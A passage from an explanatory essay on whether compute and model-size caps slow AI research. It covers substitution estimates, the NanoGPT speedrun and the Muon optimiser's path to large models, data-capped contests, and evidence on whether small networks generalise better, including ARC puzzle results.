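| −0.4 | 6 times | 69% | 24% | 2.6 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 67% | 18% | Impossible |
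| No substitution | No gain | 50% | 10% | Impossible |

Except in the extreme case, halving compute reduces speed by about 30% whatever the value of $\rho$. That value matters much more for severe caps and for plans that rely on extra labour.

For mild caps, the weight $a$ matters more. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* sets this weight on compute at about two-thirds. With $\rho$ at 0, half the compute would then give 63% of the speed, and a tenth would give 22%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, which matches the row where $\rho$ is 0. Like many of the numbers in this debate, that is an assumption rather than a measurement.

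### Estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate from AI laboratories' behaviour how easily compute can replace researchers. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, laboratories should respond by buying so much more of it that its share of their budgets rises. If they need the two in fairly fixed proportions, compute's share should fall, because the compute used per researcher now costs less relative to wages.

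Whitfill and Wu found that the share of spending on compute had risen, which implies that compute and research labor are good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, of 2.58. Since $\rho = (\sigma - 1)/\sigma$, this gives a $\rho$ of about 0.6, the top row of the table.

They then tried assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just compute. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. Under this assumption, the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the bottom row of the table.

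So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each laboratory used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Their second estimate is about the number of frontier-size experiments a laboratory could run, but because of this assumption, that number never changes in their data.

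The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. But the two sources may define research compute differently. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results.

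Whitfill and Wu also tested several variations and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But one variation, which calculated the price of compute differently, lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.12, which implies a bottleneck rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

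Other researchers borrow a value of $\sigma$ from elsewhere in the economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses $\sigma = 0.61$, from Epoch AI's economic model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value implies a $\rho$ of about −0.64 and, with equal weights, a top speed of only three times today's. But Tadepalli applies the value of $\sigma$ to how well AI labour can replace human labour across research tasks, and says shortages of compute for experiments are outside the model.

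Forethought's essay gives several reasons to distrust values taken from the wider economy, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15:

- Most of them describe the short run. Over a longer period, companies reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of $\rho$ move closer to zero.
- They measure the effect of adding more workers and not of having better or faster ones, which probably matters more in research.
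- They come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and say little about changes of a thousandfold.
- They describe factories, which have no equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller model.

The essay also argues that low values of $\rho$ have implausible consequences. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their organisation's best. With $\rho$ at −0.4, even unlimited labour would make progress slightly less than six times as fast. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but the comparison shows how strong an assumption −0.4 is. The essay concludes that $\rho$ is likely between −0.2 and 0.

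The point about the long run suggests that a cap on computing power hurts most when it is new, and less once a team has learned to work within it. That may be the best economic argument for caps, though it implies only that the loss shrinks. Research on companies suggests that a cap might bring a gain, but nobody has measured such a gain in AI research.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and Cunningham and colleagues both propose giving research teams randomly assigned compute budgets, which could partly settle the question. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest two cheaper versions. One is to use AI agents as the researchers, and the other is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

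We probably couldn't learn much about $\rho$ from the managers' answers, because doubling is too small a change. With equal weights, twice the compute would raise the speed by a factor of 1.41 if $\rho$ were 0 and 1.33 if it were −1, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the compute would raise it by a factor of 3.2 or 1.8, which is a much clearer difference, but few managers have seen compute change that much while everything else stayed the same.

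### Are experiments the bottleneck?

People who oppose caps often say that progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run, and that researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on. Laboratories' spending is consistent with this. If OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, it evidently thought experiments were worth paying for. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company spends its budget as efficiently as possible, an input's share of spending equals its proportional effect on output. A laboratory that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute would then lose about 0.67% of its research speed for each 1% of compute it gave up. But companies can misjudge what is efficient, so their spending is evidence only of how useful they believe compute to be.

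There is also evidence against a strict compute bottleneck. Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply over the past decade. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed. It did not, so researchers must have learned a good deal from smaller ones. Barnett's list supports this, since many inventions later used in large models began as small tests.

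More compute may also stop helping at some point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments side by side, but it can't shorten a chain in which each step depends on the last. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. If a laboratory already has more compute than it can coordinate, a cap that removes only the excess would barely slow its research. Trammell suggests testing this by giving growing numbers of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This would show where the excess begins for that kind of problem.

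The growing use of AI agents in research gives compute caps another way to slow progress. The formula treats compute and labour as separate, so a laboratory that loses chips keeps its researchers, but AI agents also run on chips. If agents did all the research and a cap halved the laboratory's total compute, it could halve both $K$ and $L$, and progress would be half as fast whatever the value of $\rho$. Unlike human researchers, agents use more of the scarce compute when they respond to a shortage by thinking harder. A cap that covered only experiments would not restrict the compute used to run agents, so it could slow progress less than a cap on all compute.

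Much of the disagreement is about whether results from small experiments hold in large models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson treats this question as the crux of the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. If most results carry over, a team with few chips can replace large experiments with small ones, and its inventiveness can help a great deal. If the important ones don't, as with the Chinchilla correction, the team may apply its ingenuity to the wrong problem.

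## Whether methods found on small budgets work at large scale

One way to check whether methods found on small budgets work at large scale is to follow individual inventions. Several public contests set a small budget and let anyone compete to do the most with it. Their records show what people invented within that budget, and laboratories have sometimes tried these inventions in much larger models. Most of these contests involve text, which language models process in tokens (words or parts of words).

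| Contest or tool | What the rules fix | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Target loss; eight H100 chips | Shorter training time |
| NanoGPT Slowrun | 100 million tokens of text | Lower loss, with any amount of compute |
| BabyLM Challenge | 10 or 100 million words | Higher scores on language tests |
| Parameter Golf | A 16-megabyte file; ten minutes on eight H100s | Lower loss |
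| Autoresearch | Five minutes per experiment | Lower loss |
| Atari with 100,000 steps | About two hours of play per game | Higher game scores |

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants in the speedrun train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text until its loss falls to 3.28. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

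METR also sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas adapted from earlier work 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total speedup. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. In another, an AI agent noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its own settings, which people had missed for months. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, so entrants invented more once they had caught up with published research.

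Nobody knows whether most of the inventions from the NanoGPT speedrun would help a large model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the recent ones had never appeared outside the speedrun's code repository. Muon, introduced in the third record, is the exception, because several laboratories have since used it to train very large models.

### What Muon does to an update

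A model learns through many small updates to its parameters. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each parameter. The optimiser then turns the gradient into an update. AdamW, the standard optimiser, handles each parameter separately and scales its change according to how large its recent gradients have been. Muon handles a whole weight matrix at once, meaning the grid of numbers that connects one layer to the next:

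$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t \approx (M_t M_t^{\top})^{-1/2} M_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, O_t$$

Here $W$ is the weight matrix, $G$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. $M$ is a running total that keeps a fraction $\mu$ of its past value, usually 0.95. The middle formula contains the new idea. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each with its own strength, and this formula keeps the patterns but makes their strengths nearly equal so that a few strong ones don't dominate the learning.

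Suppose the running total is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

It combines a pattern of strength 10, in which all four numbers move together, with a pattern of strength 0.1, in which the two diagonal numbers move against the other two. If an optimiser rescales each number separately until all four are about 1, the weak pattern disappears. Muon instead aims for

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

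which contains both patterns in equal amounts.

Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it. It scales the matrix down to a total size of 1 and then applies the polynomial $f(x) = 3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$ five times. This takes only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly. In the example, the strengths start at about 1 and 0.01 and both end at about 0.70.

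Jordan's software repository, *Muon optimizer*, reports a gain in sample efficiency of over 30% for less than 3% more training time. Muon updates only the matrices in a network's hidden layers, so AdamW still updates the other parameters. The extra time varies with the set-up. *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that Muon's Newton-Schulz approximation takes between 2% and 17% of total training time.

### What had to change for larger models

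The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI tested Muon on larger models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Muon's advantage shrank as the researchers increased the model's size and the amount of training text, and they traced this to two faults.

The first problem was that some weights kept growing. In a model with 800 million parameters, trained on about five times the usual amount of text, the original Muon learned faster than AdamW at first, but the model's weights became so large that they threatened later progress. The remedy was to add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and was already part of AdamW. A record speedrun lasts a few minutes at most, so weights have little time to grow too large, and entrants had little reason to include weight decay.

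The second fault was that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix. The typical change to a number in a matrix whose longer side is $n$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1/32 for a side of 1,024 and 1/64 for a side of 4,096. Some matrices therefore learned too slowly, while very small ones could become unstable. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by $\sqrt{n}$ to cancel the effect, and by 0.2 to match the typical size of AdamW's updates. With both corrections, the rule becomes

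$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(0.2\sqrt{n}\;O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of weight decay. A team can now keep the settings it has already tuned for AdamW. Liu and colleagues estimated that the corrected Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to train an equally good model. They used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.

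Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a third fault, which appeared at a larger size. A transformer determines how much one token attends to another by multiplying a "query" from the first by a "key" from the second. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, some of these scores exceeded 1,000, which often makes training unstable. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, acts whenever a score passes 100, shrinking the weights that produce the queries and keys by the same factor to bring the score back to 100. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

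This fault probably could not have shown up in the speedrun, because entrants had already adopted QK-norm, a technique that keeps queries and keys to a standard size. Kimi K2's attention design rules out QK-norm, but *DeepSeek-V4 (2026)* uses a version of it and does not use QK-Clip. So a small model and a large one can differ in design as well as size, and a method that is safe in one may fail in the other because of the design difference.

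Other laboratories have since refined Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026)* uses a version that treats each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations) separately, and reports that two other Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also benefited from it. *Motif 3 (2026)* describes a problem that hardly arises on a single machine. Muon needs a whole matrix at once, but large models spread each matrix over many chips. Earlier software made all of those chips repeat the same calculation, so the Motif team gave each matrix to one chip.

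Muon came from a tightly capped contest and helped to train models with thousands of times as many parameters as the contest's. Its inventors used eight chips or fewer, so their work would have fit within Barnett's cap on hardware. But the original version did not work well on the larger models, and it took a laboratory with far more compute to find out why.

### Contests that ration data

The Slowrun limits training text but not compute, so entrants can use methods too slow for the speedrun, such as very large models with strong protection against memorising the text. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks. The team trained ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each on 100 million tokens, and together they matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach. Feigenbaum and colleagues also improved BBF by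 averaging several networks, so groups of models have helped under two different data caps.

The organisers argue that compute grows faster than the supply of text, so developers will eventually need ways to use extra compute to learn better from the same text. Moonshot already treats good text as scarce. It had a language model rewrite passages ten times and trained an early version of Kimi K2 once on each version. That early version answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% when trained ten times on the original passages.

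However, the Slowrun's method would be hard to copy directly at that scale. Its group of models had 180 parameters for every token of training text. At that ratio, training on Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would require almost 3 quadrillion parameters, about 2,700 times as many as Kimi K2 has. A laboratory could use a smaller group or train one model to imitate the group, but it might not get the same tenfold gain.

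The BabyLM contest limits training text to amounts based on childhood. Its *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) offered tracks with 10 million and 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what children encounter. A third track limited only the amount of text, so entrants could choose its kind or add data other than text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge (2025)* reports that the winners of the first round used a design called LTG-BERT and scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried curriculum learning, which presents easier material first, but it seldom helped much.

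LTG-BERT learns by filling in blanks in a passage, and its design hasn't spread to the leading general models, which learn by predicting the next token. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge (2024)* reports that entries that used more training compute generally scored higher, the same pattern as in Atari.

The Atari cap is the oldest of the limits here. Kaiser and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with an agent that learned to predict each game and practised on those predictions. Within months, other researchers showed that a conventional descendant of DQN could do better by reusing its stored experience more often. Later agents also shifted the pictures by a few pixels so that the network couldn't memorise them, learned to predict their own future internal states, and reset parts of the network. By 2023, BBF had combined these techniques with a larger network.

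Several of the Atari methods spread to simulated robot control. The four-legged robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes also relied on many network updates for each step of experience. The methods still handle delayed controls poorly, as Carmack found. Language model developers have less use for them, because a model can generate new attempts at a problem far more easily than a robot can. The methods have therefore spread to other problems where experience is hard to collect, but much less to large general models.

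### Contests that ration size or time

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026, requiring the trained model and its training code to fit together in 16 megabytes. *What Parameter Golf taught us*, by OpenAI, reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, most of whom used AI coding agents. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte (roughly one character) of unseen text using the model.

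The limit on size seems to have mattered more than the limit on time. OpenAI's baseline model improved only to a score of 1.2074 after training for four hours instead of ten minutes. Entrants did much better by tuning carefully, storing each weight with fewer bits, and letting the model adapt to each document as it read. Storing weights with fewer bits also makes large models cheaper to run, but we learn little from it about how to make them more capable. Individual techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1%, and most helped less when added to already strong entries.

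A few ideas from the contests resemble work at large laboratories. One entry used a compact lookup table to give the model extra information about each adjacent pair of tokens. A similar idea had already set a speedrun record. METR traces part of that idea to Engram, a DeepSeek technique now included in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so in this case the idea moved from a large laboratory to the contests.

Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits a small training program, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change only if the result improves, and repeats this all night on a single chip. He reported that about 20 changes found in two days on a 12-layer model also helped a 24-layer one, and that together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes did transfer to a larger model, but both models are tiny by current standards.

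A rule that keeps every apparent improvement also keeps lucky results. In a later experiment, METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun and then retested their final programs. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thinks they were modest compared with what people had achieved. Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the speedrun limited to optimisers and logged about 10,000 runs. The agents reached 2,930 training steps, beating the human record of 2,990. They were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but produced few new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

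Results from such small tests cost very little to check. METR notes that a speedrun takes under two minutes, though entrants must average many runs, whereas a laboratory might spend millions of dollars to learn whether a new training method helps a frontier model. The speedrun is therefore a cheap first filter, as long as the ideas that pass it tend to work at scale.

### Whether small rankings predict large ones

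Optimisers have had the most systematic test. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned each optimiser carefully. Changing one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast as in a widely used baseline, so many of the twofold speedups that inventors had claimed for new optimisers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW.

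With fair tuning, no optimiser beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. Muon and the other optimisers that handle whole matrices did best on the smaller models, but their advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at the smallest size to 1.1 at the largest. The ranking also depended on how much text the model saw. Muon led at the usual amount, but two other matrix methods, Kron and Soap, overtook it at eight times that amount.

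Comparisons made partway through training were also misleading. Developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of different optimisers can cross as this happens. A speedrun entry completes its own schedule, which avoids the simplest form of this mistake. But all contests with a short time limit favour ideas that improve results early, and an idea that helps only after days of training will look like a failure. This bias has grown in the speedrun as the record has fallen to about a minute and a half.

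Muon was evidently useful for a model the size of Kimi K2, which it would not have been if its advantage had kept shrinking. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond (2026)* tested models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, in runs of up to about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on everything except one type of weight in a non-transformer part of the network. Muon's advantage may have shrunk in Wen and colleagues' tests partly because they measured the 1.1-fold figure at eight times the usual amount of text.

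Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, may explain more. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Muon kept improving as the batches grew and AdamW did not. Large batches suit large training runs because they let many chips work at once. In a rival study, improved versions of AdamW beat Muon, which Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to the study's small batches. The rival team seems to have worked on one to eight H100s, where small batches are more practical, so its hardware budget may have influenced which optimiser won.

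In a broader test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from replacing SGD, an older optimiser, with Adam, the basis of AdamW, stayed about the same at every size they tried. So did the gain from refining the transformer. A small contest would probably rank such changes correctly, but it would undervalue the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, which brought most of the progress.

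Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the pattern. Laboratories were increasing their compute throughout this period, so they looked for methods that would benefit from more compute and may have neglected methods that suit small budgets. If so, researchers could have found more under a compute cap than the record shows. Methods found under a cap might still be of little use to a developer with a large budget.

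Laboratories use small experiments to make decisions about large models, but they run each experiment at several sizes. To decide how many "experts", or specialised sub-networks, Kimi K2 should contain, Moonshot trained models with different numbers of experts across a range of compute budgets and fitted a curve for each number. More experts gave a lower loss for the same compute, so it chose 384, of which each token uses 8. Doubling the number of attention heads improved loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% at four budgets from 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which did not justify the extra resources needed to run the model.

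A contest could use this method by having entrants submit the same idea at several model sizes and scoring how its advantage changes with size. The speedrun already has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters. An idea that helps more there than on the 124-million track would be a better candidate for a large model, although the two tracks differ only threefold in size and Kimi K2 is far larger than both.

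## Whether smaller learners learn more general rules

Besides making experiments cheaper, small models may learn more general rules. According to an old argument, a learner with little capacity cannot store every example it meets, so it has to find the rule behind them, while a larger one can memorize them. If so, limiting a model's size would push it towards the general abilities that AGI needs.

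There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A learner with room for all of them can store a table, but the table has no entry for 100 + 7. If it has room for only a hundred, it has to learn how to carry, which works for numbers of any length.

### What the theory guarantees

Anselm Blumer and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in "Occam's Razor" (1987). Suppose a rule takes $b$ bits to write down, in a language fixed beforehand, and fits all $m$ training examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

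$$\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

A rule that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are only $2^b$ rules of $b$ bits, so if $b$ is small, it is unlikely that any bad rule fits them all by luck. With 10,000 examples and $\delta$ at 1%, a 100-bit rule that fits every example has an error rate of at most 0.7%. For a 10,000-bit rule the limit is 69%, which is almost no guarantee.

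The formula depends on the length of the rule, however, and not on the capacity of the learner that found it, so a huge network can still learn a short rule. If a network is too small to represent any rule that fits the examples, the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source, so a program could meet it for Sudoku and be unable to do anything else.

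### Starting small

The best-known experiment on the idea is in "Learning and development in neural networks" (1993) by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. He trained a network to read sentences in an artificial language and predict each next word. Some sentences had clauses inside them. In "boy who chases dogs sees girl", for example, the network had to remember that "sees" goes with "boy", not "dogs".

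Networks failed when Elman gave them the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he gave them simple sentences first. They also succeeded with the full mixture if he restricted their memory, wiping it after every third or fourth word and then lengthening the interval in stages until he stopped wiping it. He reasoned that a network with a short memory can learn only short, simple relationships, which then help it learn long ones. This fitted a proposal by the psychologist Elissa Newport, who thought children learn languages better than adults partly because they take in less at a time.

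Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the benefit of starting small. In "Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence" (1999), networks that started with the full language and a full memory learned it without trouble. When Rohde and Plaut made the language more like English by restricting which nouns made sense with which verbs, starting small made learning worse. They suspected that Elman's unrestricted networks had failed because of their training settings, including starting weights very close to zero.

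So the best-known evidence for starting small may have come from a badly tuned comparison, like the claims for new optimisers that rested on a poorly tuned AdamW. BabyLM entrants who presented easier text first seldom gained much from it, which also weakens the case for starting small. Even when Elman's memory limit worked, it was temporary, since his networks eventually needed their full memory.

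### A small genome and a large brain

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and identifying the neuron at the end of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need nearly 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, roughly 600,000 times fewer. In "A critique of pure learning" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador concludes that the genome must instead hold rules for wiring a brain. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours circuits general enough to be useful in many situations.

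Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this on artificial networks in "Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck" (2024). They trained a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one, compressing the large network by several orders of magnitude. The regenerated network often worked nearly as well as the original before any further training. It also adapted better to new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones.

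This is some of the better evidence that compression helps a system generalise. But the bottleneck limits only the description from which the brain is built. The brain itself is enormous and goes on learning for decades, so the biology gives no reason to build a small one.

The author of an online essay about AI risk concludes that limits on size lead to more general rules, and treats this as a warning. The author argues that skulls, hips and food supplies kept human brains from growing, so humans had to develop better abstractions, while elephants and whales could simply get bigger. On this view, AI developers are currently relying on size too, and a hard limit would force them to find better abstractions. An AI that could invent rules instead of interpolating between known ones might then improve dangerously fast. The essay's example of such a limit is SB 1047, a bill that California's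 governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train.

A reader objected that the expense of large training runs already gives developers every reason to look for better abstractions. The author replied that abstraction is so hard that developers will scale up first if they still can. This is a fair description of the past few years, but it assumes that the abstractions are there for a small system to find. The comparison with animals is also shaky, because humans have larger brains than chimpanzees, by a factor of about three, and more cortical neurons than elephants, around 16 billion to 6 billion. Pilot whales appear to have more cortical neurons than humans, however, which supports the essay. SB 1047 would not have been a hard limit, since it attached safety duties to large models without forbidding them.

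### When bigger models generalise better

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that test error often falls, rises, and then falls again as a model grows, a pattern they called double descent. The second fall begins beyond the size at which the model fits its training data exactly, and it sometimes takes the error below its earlier minimum. Textbooks used to teach only the first fall and the rise, which was said to come once the model had enough parameters to memorise its training data.

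A small example with thermometers shows how it can happen. Suppose we want to estimate the temperature from several cheap thermometers, each about a degree off in a random direction. The model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. We have two days of training data and a third day for testing:

| | True temperature | Thermometer A | Thermometer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
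| Day 2 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Day 3 (test) | 15 | 14 | 16 |

With no thermometers, the model can only answer 0, which is 15 degrees wrong on the third day. With A alone, the best weight is 0.98, which gives 13.7 on the third day, an error of 1.3. With both, the model has two weights for two training days, so exactly one pair of weights, −1.11 for A and 2.22 for B, fits perfectly. These weights make no physical sense because they fit the random errors of those days, and on the third day they give 20, an error of 5.

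With 98 more thermometers, infinitely many sets of weights fit the two training days exactly. The usual training method, starting from zero, ends at the set with the smallest weights, which gives every thermometer a weight of about 0.01. This is roughly the same as averaging the readings, so the random errors mostly cancel and the model is typically off by about a tenth of a degree.

The model with 100 weights found a simpler rule than the model with two because many sets of its weights fit the data perfectly, and the training method led to one with small weights. A direct penalty on large weights has the same effect in the small model. If we add ten times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error, the two-thermometer model ends up with weights of about 0.5 each and gives 15.0 on the third day.

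Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in much larger networks for recognising images and translating text (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019). In a middle range of sizes, even adding training data could make the results worse. Double descent is strongest when the training data contain errors, and good regularisation (penalties like the one on the weights) can remove most of the bump.

This undermines the argument for capping model size but not the idea behind it. Pressure towards simple solutions helps, and it is a deliberate constraint. But researchers can apply it to a model of any size, and limiting parameters is a crude way to do so. A small model does outperform one just large enough to memorise its data, which may be why researchers believed for so long that smaller was safer.

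### Small networks on ARC puzzles

In 2025 and 2026, several very small networks revived interest in the argument by doing surprisingly well on ARC, Chollet's puzzle benchmark. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and usually gets two attempts. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025.

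The first of these networks to attract wide attention was HRM, which the Singapore laboratory Sapient presented in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Its 27 million parameters are divided between a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", and it repeatedly refines a draft answer. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced both parts with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), and got better results with 7 million parameters. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and applies the compression argument literally. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it starts from random weights on each puzzle and searches for the shortest description of that puzzle alone.

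Others used more conventional transformers. mvakde trained one from scratch on a gaming graphics card (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million parameters. Faisal (2026) reports the latest result, in a single sentence of *ARC Prize 2026*, for a model with 76 million parameters that was also trained from scratch.

| System | Parameters | Reported training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
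|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming card | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | About 3 days on four H100s | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | $149, including answering | 41% | 5% |
| 67-cent transformer | Not stated | 1.5 hours on a gaming card | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | Just over 4 hours on one H100, including answering | About 76% | About 17% |
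| Unnamed model | 76 million | Not stated | Not stated | 35.69% |

These scores come mostly from public puzzles, and models can score lower on hidden ones. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested it on hidden puzzles.

For comparison, TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that two large general models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score 97–98% on ARC-AGI-1 at 50 to 60 cents a puzzle. The small networks stand out for their size and cost rather than their scores.

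### How much of this is smallness

The best evidence that smallness itself helps comes from Sudoku. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on 1,000 very hard puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways, and tested it on 423,000 others. With two layers it solved 87.4%, and with four layers only 79.5%, though the four-layer network ran fewer rounds so that both did about the same amount of calculation. Adding capacity through specialised sub-networks also made the results much worse. The compression argument predicts this. Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks the larger network probably did worse because it had too little data, and admits having no theory of why repeated refinement works so much better than a bigger, deeper network.

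Several people have varied the size of ordinary transformers on ARC, and the larger ones did better. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* gives scores for one design at three sizes, with one attempt per puzzle. After 3.4 billion tokens of training, the 7-million-parameter version solved 4.4% and the 50-million version 8.5%. The 440-million version reached 9.25% after only 0.8 billion tokens. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, which describes an earlier version of the 67-cent model, mvakde's best guess is that the method works through compression, but performance seemed to improve with more layers. Cognizant's eight-model ensemble also beat its single model by about four points on ARC-AGI-1.

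Size alone can't explain the 76-million-parameter model's score either. The model is almost exactly as large as Cognizant's and scored about twice as high on ARC-AGI-2, though possibly on different puzzles. Faisal gives no method, so we can't yet tell what made the difference.

Most of the performance seems to come from training on the test puzzles' own examples. The networks adjust their weights to fit the worked pairs from the puzzles they will have to solve, without seeing the answers. The contest allows this because the pairs are part of the question. In N8python's experiments, this training, together with a vote over 128 transformed versions of each puzzle and a second guess, raised the 50-million-parameter model's score from 9% to 47.75%, far more than any change in size did.

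ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* took HRM apart to see which pieces mattered:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points, so the planner and worker mattered little.
- Letting the network refine its answer once during training added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.
- With training on the evaluation puzzles' examples alone, and none of the 560 other puzzles, HRM still scored 31% instead of 41%.
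- Recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of the puzzles were essential, but 300 per puzzle did almost as well as the 1,000 Sapient used.

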